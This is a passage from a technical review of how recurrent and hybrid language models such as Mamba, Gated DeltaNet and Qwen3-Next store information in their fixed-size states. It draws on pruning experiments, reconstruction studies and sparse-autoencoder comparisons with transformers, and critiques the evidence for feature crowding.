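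The results for a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters depend heavily on the test. "Needle" is the share of planted items the model finds in 4,000 tokens of text, and SWDE tests whether it can extract facts from web pages.

| Channels removed | Selected by | WikiText-2 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Needle | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8 | 9.7 | 81.3 | 51.2 |
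| 30% | Gradient | 15.9 | 9.9 | 75.6 | 45.8 |
| 50% | Gradient | 16.4 | 10.5 | 65.7 | 37.7 |
| 50% | Factorisation | 16.3 | 12.0 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| 50% | Chance | 16.9 | 11.5 | – | – |
| 75% | Gradient | 17.8 | 12.5 | – | – |

Deleting half of the state barely hurts WikiText-2 perplexity, even when the half is chosen at random. Some pruned models do better than the original, probably because of the extra training. But recall already suffers when 30% of the state is deleted, and at 50% the model loses about a quarter of its score on SWDE. Nazari and Rusch conclude that the finite capacity "begins to bind" at this point.

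Perplexity can miss a loss of recall because few tokens in ordinary text depend on recall. The interference calculation predicts this loss, since halving $d_k$ doubles the noise from other writes when keys are random. Another explanation is that fine-tuning on ordinary web text repaired the model's predictions better than its recall.

Some models tolerate pruning less well without fine-tuning. The WikiText-2 perplexity of Mamba-Codestral-7B, a Mamba-2 model for code, rose from 14.5 to 16.7 when Nazari and Rusch removed half of its channels by the gradient method. It rose to 25.7 when they instead removed the channels with the smallest weights.

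Deleting channels is a crude way to exploit a low rank, because the few directions that matter may not align with channels. *SPARE* projects the keys of each head onto their main directions, and keeps more directions for heads whose states are more spread out. With its state reduced this way to a quarter of the original size, and without fine-tuning, a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet scored 60.4% on a four-choice retrieval test, down from 70.5%. With channel deletion it scored 33.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

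So most, but not all, of what retrieval needs lies in a few directions per head, spread across many channels. Prediction loss also rose, from 2.29 to 2.53 nats, and the average score on three question-answering tasks fell from 41% to 32%. Some of the damage may come from how *SPARE* chooses directions. It fixes them in advance from the keys, so they may not match the strongest components of a particular state.

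Jiang and colleagues avoid that problem by updating the components as the text goes on and dropping only those that are weak at the time. Their system cut the peak memory for states by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 without losing accuracy. Storing 15 components of a 128-by-128 state should cut memory by a factor of more than 4. Buffers account for part of the gap, but the system may also have needed more components than the 99% figure suggests.

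Sun and colleagues removed whole heads from Qwen3-Next, and the heads with many components turned out to matter less:

| Heads removed | Needle | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Those with many components | 90.6 | 96.9 | 68.8 |
| Those with few components | 46.9 | 75.0 | 25.0 |

They suggest that the heads with many components take in every token and fill up with noise, while the others keep a few clean directions for particular jobs. If so, a high rank can indicate noise instead of useful storage. In the version of the model trained for step-by-step reasoning, however, removing the heads with many components cut the needle score from 90.6 to 62.5. The exact scores call for some caution because each is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests test sets of 32 questions. The difference between 93.8 and 90.6 would then be a single question.

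### Rebuilding text from a state

Another way to find out what a state holds is to try to reconstruct the text from it. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) ran a frozen Mamba model on a passage, then passed its final state to a second Mamba, the decoder, trained to reproduce the passage. They used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and passages of 4 to 256 tokens, with a separate decoder for each length.

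For the smallest model, word overlap between the original and the reconstruction fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. In news text, its reconstructions left out 51% of numbers and 36% of organisation names, compared with 23% and 12% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Mathematical text scored much lower than web text at 256 tokens (41.6 against 69.7), and tweets in African American English scored somewhat lower than matched tweets in Standard American English (59.7 against 65.3).

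This resembles how the small networks dropped some features to keep others, but a lack of space can't fully explain it. The smallest Mamba's state has about 590,000 values, while 256 tokens carry at most about 4,000 bits. Hossain and colleagues point to the training data instead. In a sample of it, each distinct number appeared only 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner ("the", "a" and the like).

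The decoder is a language model, so it may also fill in a likely "the" that the state didn't record. Such a guess can reduce the measured omission even if it is in the wrong position, because the measure only compares how often a token occurs in the original and in the reconstruction. On strings of random numbers, where guessing doesn't help, the overlap at 256 tokens was 0.5. So the experiment probably overstates how well the state keeps common words. It may also understate how well the state keeps rare ones, since a better decoder might find them.

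It isn't clear whether models lose early or late tokens in a passage more often. Hossain and colleagues write that Mamba loses early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but the caption of their plot of errors by position says that late tokens are lost more often.

### Room to store, but the wrong things stored

A fairer test of capacity gives the model very little to remember. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) asked Mamba-2 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for one phone number from a long list. They named the person before the list, so the model could ignore every other entry and keep only ten digits. Accuracy still fell steadily as the list grew.

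Yarden and colleagues then marked the target entry by putting a word in front of it. This more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. To test whether the marker improved storage or retrieval, they replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained linear probes to recover the target's profession from the state. The probes did better with the marker and began to succeed at earlier layers, so the model had not properly stored the unmarked entry in its state.

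The cause was the gate that sets how strongly each token enters the state. Copying the gate's values for the target's ten digits from the marked run into the unmarked one raised accuracy nearly to the marked level, and copying them the other way lowered it. Scaling up the gate on those digits made accuracy almost perfect, so the state had room for the number. Without the marker, the model takes nearly ten layers to identify the target entry, and the gates respond several layers after that. Many of the layers that should have stored the number come before that point and don't store it.

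*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) studies Mamba-2's failures on texts longer than those it saw in training, and attributes them to states that are too large, which leave the model unable to forget. If the state never fills up during training, training does little to teach the model to clear it. The state could then become badly crowded on a long text, even though it was underused at the training lengths.

### Do attention layers take over recall?

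The recurrent layers in hybrid models don't have to store everything, because these models also have a key-value cache. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Next and Kimi-Linear a text with one planted item, then erased either the key-value cache or the recurrent states before testing whether the models could retrieve it. Both models failed every time without the key-value cache. Erasing the recurrent states lowered accuracy from 100% to 99% in Qwen3-Next and didn't change it in Kimi-Linear.

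Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, did the same with more kinds of task. In one task, the model looks up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries. In another, the text contains an instruction to answer only in a certain language, followed by a question in English. The intact models score at least 0.94 on both.

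| Model | Dictionary, cache only | Dictionary, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The split is less clean in the largest Falcon. Erasing half of a model's memory puts it in a situation absent from its training, which could itself cause failures. To rule this out, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the first text's dictionary value in the language requested in the second.

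The states do hold content, however. Given only the state after a list of related words such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", Qwen3.5-4B recognised words from the list 98% of the time. But it also accepted closely related words that weren't there, such as "sleep", 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", it accepted compounds like "sunlight" in 32% of cases, compared with 18% or 5% when only one of the two parts had appeared. These are the mistakes one would expect from a sum that preserves features but not which of them belonged together. The association lists had at most ten words, so lack of space is an unlikely cause.

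Erasing a state also differs from removing the recurrent layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight entries and asked for one of them. They then replaced the states of three recurrent layers, just before the last token, with those from a run that asked about a different entry. In 99% of cases the model answered the other run's question. The recurrent state holds which entry to look for, and attention does the lookup. This may be why removing heads from Qwen3-Next ruined retrieval while erasing its stored states did not. With the heads still in place, the model can process the question afresh.

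Attention layers therefore handle exact recall in place of the state, at least in the simple tasks. Yu and colleagues warn that states still matter when a model has to track several items or reason over a text. Attention's role in recall also explains a contrast in the pruning results. When Nazari and Rusch halved the recurrent states of the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, it still found every planted item, and its SWDE score fell only from 92.7 to 92.3. Low-rank states in hybrids are therefore weak evidence about purely recurrent models, and most of the largest models with published spectra are hybrids.

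### What a low rank can mean

A low effective rank is compatible with at least three situations. The state may have *spare capacity*, storing few features and leaving most directions free. The features may be *crowded* into the few directions the model uses, which would make the real $m$ much smaller than the nominal $m$ and the storage load higher. Or a large shared component may mask a *tail* of weak components that hold the details of the text.

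The most natural reading is that hybrids have spare capacity, because they can still recall after losing half of the state. In purely recurrent models, the tail of weaker directions seems more likely to be useful than spare. The strongest directions probably carry much the same content for every text, as they do in hybrids, and removing a part of the state that barely affects perplexity still hurts recall. None of these studies counts the features a state holds, so there is no direct evidence for crowding.

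Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, more closely measure how much state a model uses. They write a layer as a matrix from inputs to outputs, take the block that maps past inputs to future outputs, and compute its rank. For a layer with fixed weights, this rank is the size of the smallest state that could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. If a state has 128 components but later queries read only 5 of them, its effective state-size is at most 5.

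Among small models trained on recall tasks, those with a larger effective state-size were more accurate. The measure also applies to attention, so it allows a fairer comparison between recurrent states and key-value caches. However, it gives only a lower bound on the state needed by layers whose gates and keys depend on the input, and it counts directions rather than features.

To tell the three situations apart, a researcher could plant a known number of facts in otherwise ordinary text, subtract the average state over many unrelated texts of the same length, and train a linear probe for each fact on what remains. Increasing the number of facts and deleting the weakest components should then have different effects:

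| Situation | Directions left after subtracting the average | With more planted facts | With the weak components deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Few | New directions fill up, and the probes stay accurate | Little changes |
| Crowding | Few | Readable facts come to outnumber the directions, and errors grow | Little changes |
| Useful tail | Many | The tail grows | The probes and the model's own recall fail |

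The probes matter because a model can fail to recall a fact that its state still holds. Yarden and colleagues' probes for professions are a start, but they recover one target per text. With many facts per text, researchers could measure a trained state's storage load by dividing the number of facts the probes can read by the number of directions that remain.

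## Sparse autoencoders on the layer outputs of Mamba and transformers

Researchers comparing SAEs on Mamba and transformers have mostly trained them on the residual stream, which has a fixed width in both architectures, so these comparisons test the recurrent state only indirectly. In Mamba-130M, the smallest Mamba model, each layer's state holds about 24,600 numbers, while the residual stream has 768. The SAE's input contains only the information that the layers have read out of their states into those 768 numbers.

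A crowded state could still affect the residual stream. If interference between writes blurred what a layer reads from the state, features that depend on distant tokens would be noisier in Mamba than in a transformer, or missing. Finding no such difference would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the two residual streams could look alike even if the state were badly crowded.

### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

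*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison so far, using Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M. The two models share a tokenizer, a training dataset and a residual-stream width of 768, but Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models. Each SAE had 24,576 atoms and was trained with an L1 penalty to keep their activations sparse.

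They then ran a million tokens of text through both models and recorded how strongly each atom fired on each token. For every Pythia atom $i$, they looked for the Mamba atom $j$, in any layer, whose activations $v_j$ correlated best with its own:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of an atom's activations. A score of 1 means the two atoms fire on the same tokens in the same proportions.

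This score is hard to interpret alone. The search covers about 590,000 Mamba atoms, and the best of so many candidates will correlate somewhat with anything. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search on random dictionaries with as many atoms and the same sparsity, and the average was below 0.2. Even two SAEs trained on the same model don't match perfectly. To measure how closely they match, Wang and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia, and another set on a Pythia trained with a different random seed.

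| Pythia atoms matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random dictionary | below 0.2 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| SAEs on a second Pythia, trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |

The average match with Mamba was 0.319 short of perfect. SAE training alone accounted for 0.194 of this and the model's random seed for another 0.081. The change of architecture accounted for the remaining 0.044, or about 14% of the shortfall. This split is approximate because averages of best matches don't strictly add up. Over a quarter of Pythia's atoms had a match in Mamba above 0.95. For more than 60% of Pythia's atoms, the best match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia.

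That gap of 0.044 would include any loss from SAEs working worse on Mamba, because a noisy Mamba dictionary would contain fewer good matches for Pythia's atoms, just as a dictionary of unfamiliar features would. The gap may be slightly too small, because the search in Mamba covers twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidates, as the search in the second Pythia. It is still good evidence that SAEs on Mamba's residual stream find most of what they find in a transformer's.

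The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues changed the SAEs, the text and the models:

| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to second Pythia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.044 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.032 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.037 |
| Computer code instead of general text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.055 |

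In the opposite direction, Mamba's atoms matched Pythia's with an average score of 0.74, higher than the score between the two Pythias. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's early layers, because several of them hold mostly simple features, which match easily.

The atoms of RWKV, another recurrent model, had an average similarity of only 0.49 to their best matches in Pythia and 0.55 to those in Mamba. In the other direction, the average similarity to matches in RWKV was 0.61 for Pythia's atoms and 0.71 for Mamba's. RWKV therefore seems to have many atoms that neither of the others has. These could be features peculiar to RWKV or the product of a poor dictionary, and training a second RWKV from another seed would help to tell which. The models don't group by recurrence and attention here, since Mamba's features resemble the transformer's more than RWKV's features resemble Mamba's.

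### Which features fail to match

If Mamba's small memory keeps it from representing some features, those features should be among the Pythia atoms without a good match in Mamba. Wang and colleagues looked through these atoms and had GPT-4o score atoms for complexity and for the consistency of the patterns that activated them.

The best matches between Pythia and Mamba atoms were mostly simple atoms that fire on a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Atoms for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. More complex atoms mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when the matched atoms clearly shared a theme. For example, a Pythia atom for kinds of intellectual work and a Mamba atom for words about books, videos and events correlated at only about 0.36, and each fires more strongly on different examples. Below about 0.2, most atoms fired on text with no discernible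 pattern, which suggests that they are noise from training rather than features that Mamba lacks.

The automatic scores explained only 29% of the variance in human ratings of complexity (64 atoms) and 17% in human ratings of consistency (32 atoms). The trend with complexity also appeared between the two Pythia models, so a low match with Mamba may have nothing to do with Mamba.

A low score may mean that Mamba lacks a feature, or only that the feature is complex. Wang and colleagues write that they therefore could not identify any architecture-specific feature. Complex features are also the most likely to depend on a long stretch of text, and so to degrade when the memory holds too much. The method is best at matching features such as "this token is a comma", which a model can compute without memory of earlier tokens.

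One experiment in the same paper does reach the recurrent state. Wang and colleagues gave Mamba sequences in which a token A, followed by a token B, appears again later, so that a model with a memory of the first occurrence will predict B. Just before the second A, they replaced the state of one layer with the state from a run in which a different token had followed the first A. Here is how much this lowered the model's score (logit) for B in the two layers that mattered:

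| Tokens between the two As | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 8.4 | 0.7 |

The state of layer 17 kept the association about as well over 128 tokens as over 8, while the contribution of layer 20 faded. So at least one layer of a small Mamba can preserve an item through many later writes. The experiment tests only one association per sequence, so it provides little evidence about how many the state could keep.

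Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba writes the association one token late. A short convolution at the start of each layer blends the current token with the few before it, and information about both A and B enters the state at the token after B. A Mamba write therefore corresponds less exactly to one token's cache entry than the update formula suggests.

### Why matched features don't measure crowding

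Instead of training SAEs, a researcher could compare the raw activations of two models directly. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show why this fails when features share dimensions. Suppose two networks store the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions each, but along unrelated random directions. If the features are uncorrelated, the standard similarity measures give the pair a score of roughly

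$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

With 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, this score is about 0.03, even though the networks represent exactly the same features. In simulations, a pair of networks that shared only some features could score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly.

Recovering the features with SAEs before comparing them avoids this problem. In simulations where sparse recovery was possible, Liu and colleagues found that SAEs restored most of the lost similarity. In pretrained vision models, SAE features also usually predicted another model's activations better than raw activations did.

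But a method that corrects for how tightly a model packs its features can't also measure the packing. If a transformer and a Mamba represent the same features, with a storage load of 2 in one and 10 in the other, and both SAEs recover those features, the match will be nearly perfect. The high scores that Wang and colleagues found are therefore evidence against the third claim, that of much worse dictionaries, but almost no evidence about storage load. They don't determine the active count either, since two models can have the same features while one uses more of them at a time.

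The faults of SAEs also affect matching. One dictionary may have a single atom for a feature that another splits into several. A general atom may also fail to fire on cases that a more specific atom covers, as when an "animals" atom doesn't fire on dogs because the dictionary has a separate atom for them. Both faults make the same feature look different in two models, and both depend on the dictionary's size and how sparse its activations are.

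A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models at once, giving each atom a direction in each model. An atom whose direction is near zero in one model is a candidate for a feature that only the other model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison. All of these models are transformers. Using the method on Mamba would raise the same problem with complex features. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder can give one concept two separate atoms when the models respond most strongly to different examples of it. The crosscoder's L0 also would not show how many features are active, because researchers choose it in advance, as with TopK SAEs (the 2026 crosscoders use an average of 200 active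 atoms per token pair).

### A study of whether the bottleneck causes crowding

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) ask whether Mamba's fixed-size state makes it lose concepts or crowd them together. They conclude that it does neither for almost all features, but they find some limited crowding of syntactic features.

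They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. For Pythia they used a public SAE with 32,768 atoms. For Mamba they found no suitable SAE and trained their own, with 12,288 atoms and an L1 penalty. They ignored how strongly an atom fired and recorded only whether it fired at all. Then they scored every pair of atoms by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens on which both atoms fire divided by the number on which at least one does:

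$$J(m,p) = \frac{|a_m \cap a_p|}{|a_m \cup a_p|}$$

where $a_m$ and $a_p$ are the sets of tokens on which the Mamba atom and the Pythia atom fire. Nagaraj and colleagues kept the best Pythia match, or "twin", for each Mamba atom and sorted the Mamba atoms by score:

| Category | Best Jaccard score | Mamba atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | above 0.35 | 12,285 |
| Grey matter | 0.28 to 0.35 | 2 |
| Alien | below 0.25 | 1 |

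One of the three atoms outside the aligned group fires on the "External links" headings at the end of Wikipedia articles, and another fires on the slashes in web addresses. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba uses such atoms as landmarks that trigger a reset of its state, but they didn't test this by intervening on the atoms or examining the state.

The third atom is Nagaraj and colleagues' evidence for crowding. In Mamba, it fires on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capitals in the middle of a Spanish word. The matching Pythia atom fires on the line break after a time in a table, and apparently on nothing else. They call the Mamba atom a "junk drawer". In their reading, Mamba saves room in its state for meaning by combining unrelated formatting oddities in one feature, while Pythia, with attention, can give each its own.

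### Are 99.98% of the features aligned?

The scores don't support such a strong claim. All 12,288 best matches score between 0.234 and 0.411. If two atoms each fire on 100 tokens, they share about 58 of them at a score of 0.41 and about 52 at the threshold of 0.35. Even in the closest pair, a large share of the tokens activate only one of the two atoms. With a threshold of 0.5, no atoms would have counted as aligned.

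Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores. They acknowledge this, describe the categories as a description of their data and not an absolute standard, and leave a chance baseline to future work. Without one, nobody can tell whether 0.35 is high or low. If two atoms fire independently of each other, on shares $p$ and $q$ of all tokens, their expected score is

$$J = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

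which depends heavily on how often they fire:

| Mamba atom fires on | Pythia atom fires on | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 38% | every token | 0.38 |

A score of 0.35 would be impressive for atoms that fire rarely but meaningless for atoms that fire on much of the text, and the paper gives no firing rates. The last row of the table is particularly worrying because a single Pythia atom that fires on every token would score $p$ with any Mamba atom that fires on a share $p$ of them. If nearly all the Mamba atoms fired on 35% to 41% of tokens, this one Pythia atom could produce almost the whole reported distribution, even if the two models shared no features.

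Some details suggest that the Mamba dictionary may indeed fire too densely. An atom that never fires scores 0, so a minimum of 0.234 means that none of the 12,288 atoms was dead, which is unusual for an SAE. The scores also fall in a narrow band, whereas Wang and colleagues' scores span almost the whole range. Atoms for single tokens should match nearly perfectly in any two language models with the same tokenizer. Wang and colleagues found many that did, but none of the roughly 400 million pairs that Nagaraj and colleagues compared came close to a perfect match.

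There are more benign explanations for the low ceiling. Counting every nonzero activation gives weak, noisy firing the same weight as strong firing, which lowers the score of good pairs. The study also searched only one Pythia layer. And the narrow twin in the crowding example would fit the dense-firing account poorly if it really fires only on times in tables. But Nagaraj and colleagues describe that atom by the contexts where it fires most strongly, which don't show how often it fires weakly. Either of two tests would probably settle the question: plotting a histogram of firing rates, or repeating the search after shifting one model's activations by a few hundred tokens. The shift destroys real matches but keeps the firing rates the same.

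For now, the case that Mamba and Pythia share most of their features rests on Wang and colleagues, whose baselines make the scores interpretable.

### One mixed atom

The crowding claim depends on a single pair of atoms, and the two models in it differ in much more than recurrence:

| | Mamba-130M | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 512 |
| Atoms in the dictionary | 12,288 | 32,768 |
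| Atoms per dimension | 16 | 64 |

The difference in dictionary size matters most. A small dictionary has fewer atoms for rare patterns, so it may combine several of them in one atom even if the model represents them separately. The large Pythia dictionary also has more candidates for each match, which raises the alignment scores. The difference therefore favors both of the paper's conclusions.

Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They reply that the mixture in the Mamba atom isn't arbitrary, because it combines tokens that mark boundaries and formatting. They think a shortage of atoms would have produced a more random mixture. They grant that this argument is qualitative, call the crowding claim a hypothesis, and say that a proper test needs dictionaries expanded by the same factor.

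The reply isn't very convincing. A dictionary with too few atoms should merge rare patterns first, because merging them adds the least reconstruction error, and odd bits of formatting are rare in Wikipedia prose. Merging similar patterns also adds less error than merging unrelated ones. A dictionary that is too small would therefore tend to produce just this kind of catch-all atom.

It's also unclear why a crowded memory would cause this mixture. To recognise a slash in a web address or the hyphen in "K-12", a model needs only the current token and a few before it, which Mamba's convolution supplies without the recurrent state. Mamba's residual stream isn't more cramped either, since Pythia-70M's is a third narrower. The Mamba dictionary also contains a separate atom for slashes in web addresses, the one in the "alien" category. Mamba evidently represents that pattern distinctly enough for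 an SAE to isolate it, even though the drawer atom also fires on it.

Transformer dictionaries also contain atoms that fire on a mix of unrelated text. Wang and colleagues found that most of the Pythia atoms they inspected with correlations below 0.2 were of this kind. One example can't show whether such atoms are more common in Mamba. That comparison would require dictionaries of equal size on models of equal width, and raters who score a random sample of atoms from each without knowing which model they came from. Wang and colleagues already have SAEs that meet the size and width conditions.

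### How concentrated Mamba's activations are

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that Mamba-130M routes its information through a few dominant directions, with a bottleneck at layer 20 of 24. If so, the features in that layer would have to share fewer dimensions than the layer has.

Their measurements fit this poorly. They measured how much each of 768 "subspaces" in layer 20 varies with the input. These subspaces appear to be single coordinates of the layer's activations. They counted 668 as sensitive, and for 435 of these, zeroing that coordinate alone lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%. More than half of the 768 coordinates therefore mattered individually, which suggests that the layer's computation is spread across many coordinates.

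The statistics by layer also suggest that layer 20 is not a bottleneck. It has the highest effective rank, 7.59 compared with 5.85 for the layers up to 18, and the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a layer uses its components. A layer that squeezed everything into a few directions should score low on both. In slides on the study, Mohan and colleagues equate low entropy with a bottleneck, yet they cite a spike as the sign of one at layer 20.

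Layer 20 does seem important. Removing one parameter there changed the model's output by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much predicted distributions differ) of 813, compared with 1 in the neighbouring layers. The parameter sets the layer's default step size, which controls how strongly new tokens enter the state and how fast old content fades. The result shows that the model depends on this parameter, but not that features are crowded. Mohan and colleagues report that multiplying the sensitive coordinates by a constant produced an average gain of 8.27% across several benchmarks and seven models. In their comparison of layers, however, doing this at layer 20 left accuracy on an instruction-following test at its baseline of 72.5%, and doing it at other layers lowered it.

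They also report "mild superposition" in Mamba, based on an average interference score of 0.58, but give no transformer score to compare it with. The network they call an SAE can't provide that comparison either, because it compresses 768 dimensions into 230. It summarizes the main directions but has no room to separate features that outnumber the dimensions.

One result from Mohan and colleagues counts against the close match between Mamba and Pythia. They compared Mamba with GPT-2 Small and found that activations were fairly similar (0.78) but functions were not (0.23), and that only 5% of features would transfer from one model to the other. Two atoms can fire on the same tokens while later layers use them differently, and correlations like those Wang and colleagues measured wouldn't detect this. But Mamba and GPT-2 Small were trained on different data, so architecture is only one possible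 cause of the difference.

### Following a feature through a Mamba layer

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, while a *transcoder* describes how a layer computes its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a model that takes the input of a transformer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and learns to predict the MLP's output as a sum of a few atoms. Mamba has no separate MLP because each layer mixes information between tokens and processes single tokens in one block. The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* therefore trains a transcoder on the whole block.

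The post's example comes from a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. After "I'm so", this model predicts words like "excited". If an earlier sentence mentions eating toast for breakfast, it predicts "hungry" instead, and one atom in the second layer fires strongly. Switching that atom on artificially makes the model predict "hungry" even when the story doesn't mention breakfast, and makes its stories more about food. Each past token's contribution to a layer's output can be calculated from the recurrence, and the post uses this to trace the atom back through one channel of the first layer to the word "eat".

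In this post, a Mamba layer read information from its recurrent state several tokens after it was stored, and that information became a clean, usable feature in the residual stream. This is only one feature in a tiny model on a short prompt, where the state is unlikely to be crowded, and the tracing treats the convolution and the gate as simple rescaling. The post also has no transformer for comparison and doesn't report how accurately the transcoders reproduce their layers.

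A limit that matters more for recurrent memory is that the transcoder takes only the current token's residual-stream vector as input, while the real block also uses its state. Two texts can produce the same vector at a layer but different states. The block then gives different outputs for the two texts, but the transcoder gives the same output for both. Anything the layer adds from memory that can't be predicted from the current vector becomes reconstruction error. On a long text with much to recall, that error could be large even if every feature in the state were easy to separate.

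## Sparse dictionaries learned on recurrent states and on key-value caches

An SAE trained on a layer's output misses most of the recurrent state. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trains SAEs on the state itself and appears to be the only published work that does. Its main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model whose recurrent layers are Gated DeltaNets. The paper doesn't measure how crowded the state is or compare it with a transformer's cache, so its results are only indirect evidence about how superposition differs between the two.

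### Atoms in the shape of a write

The state of one head in this model is a 128-by-128 matrix. An ordinary SAE could treat it as a list of 16,384 numbers and learn atoms of the same length. Folded back into a matrix, such an atom could have any rank up to 128, so it could blend as many as 128 separate writes. Young allows only atoms of the form

$$D_i = u_i w_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ and $w_i$ are vectors of 128 numbers. A write, $v_t k_t^\top$, has the same form, with a value in place of $u_i$ and a key in place of $w_i$. Matrices of this form have rank 1. One atom can therefore take the place of one write, and a query can read it in the usual way. It also needs only 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

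The SAE trains on accumulated states, not on writes. Young ran 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and saved each head's state after every token, which gives about five million matrices per head. Each head gets its own SAE. It subtracts the head's average state $M$ and rebuilds the rest from the 32 best atoms in a dictionary of 2,048:

$$S_t - M \approx \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } 32} a_i(t)\, u_i w_i^\top$$

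The loss is the squared error of this sum, plus a term meant to revive dead atoms.

A dictionary of 2,048 atoms is small for this purpose. It has one-eighth as many atoms as the state has entries, while SAEs on transformers usually have many more atoms than dimensions. If a state stores more than 2,048 features, the dictionary cannot give each one its own atom. Its atoms can also all be linearly independent, in which case only one set of weights produces a given sum, however many atoms are active. The recovery problem that superposition creates therefore need not arise here. The dictionary has 16 atoms for each of the 128 keys that a head can keep fully separate, but that ratio reflects the chosen dictionary size and does not measure the state's storage load.

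### Swapping one write for one atom

To test whether the atoms can substitute for the model's own writes, Young replaces the write at each tested token with the atom that has the largest weight in the SAE's code, scaled by that weight. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting prediction and the original one, so lower is better. Of the two controls, one deletes the write without replacing it, and the other inserts a random rank-1 matrix with the same weight.

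Here are the median divergences for head 4 in three layers:

| Layer | Swaps | Atom | Deletion | Random matrix | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom outperformed deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. The result doesn't depend on choosing a favorable head, since the 15 heads of layer 9 with any firings averaged 89.3%.

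Beating deletion is a low bar, though. Suppose the write is a matrix $W$, the atom $D$ has length one, their cosine is $c$, and the atom goes in with weight $a$. The squared error of the replacement is

$$\lVert W - aD \rVert^2 = \lVert W \rVert^2 - 2ac\,\lVert W \rVert + a^2$$

Deletion leaves an error of $\lVert W \rVert^2$, so the atom does better whenever $a$ is less than $2c\,\lVert W \rVert$. If the model's prediction gets worse roughly in proportion to this error, even an atom only slightly aligned with $W$ will do better than deletion if its weight is small enough.

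The atoms point only slightly in the direction of the writes. Young sorts the atoms of layer 9, head 4 into two groups: 222 that resemble the writes at the positions where they fire, with a cosine of about 0.26, and 94 that don't. At a cosine of 0.26, even a perfectly scaled atom accounts for only 7% of the write's energy. The dissimilar atoms beat deletion almost as often as the similar ones (89.0% against 91.4%). One dissimilar atom, with a cosine of about 0.01, beat deletion on 94% of its firings. When scaled up to the full size of the write, the same atom disturbed the prediction about 13 times as much as deletion did, which fits the formula.

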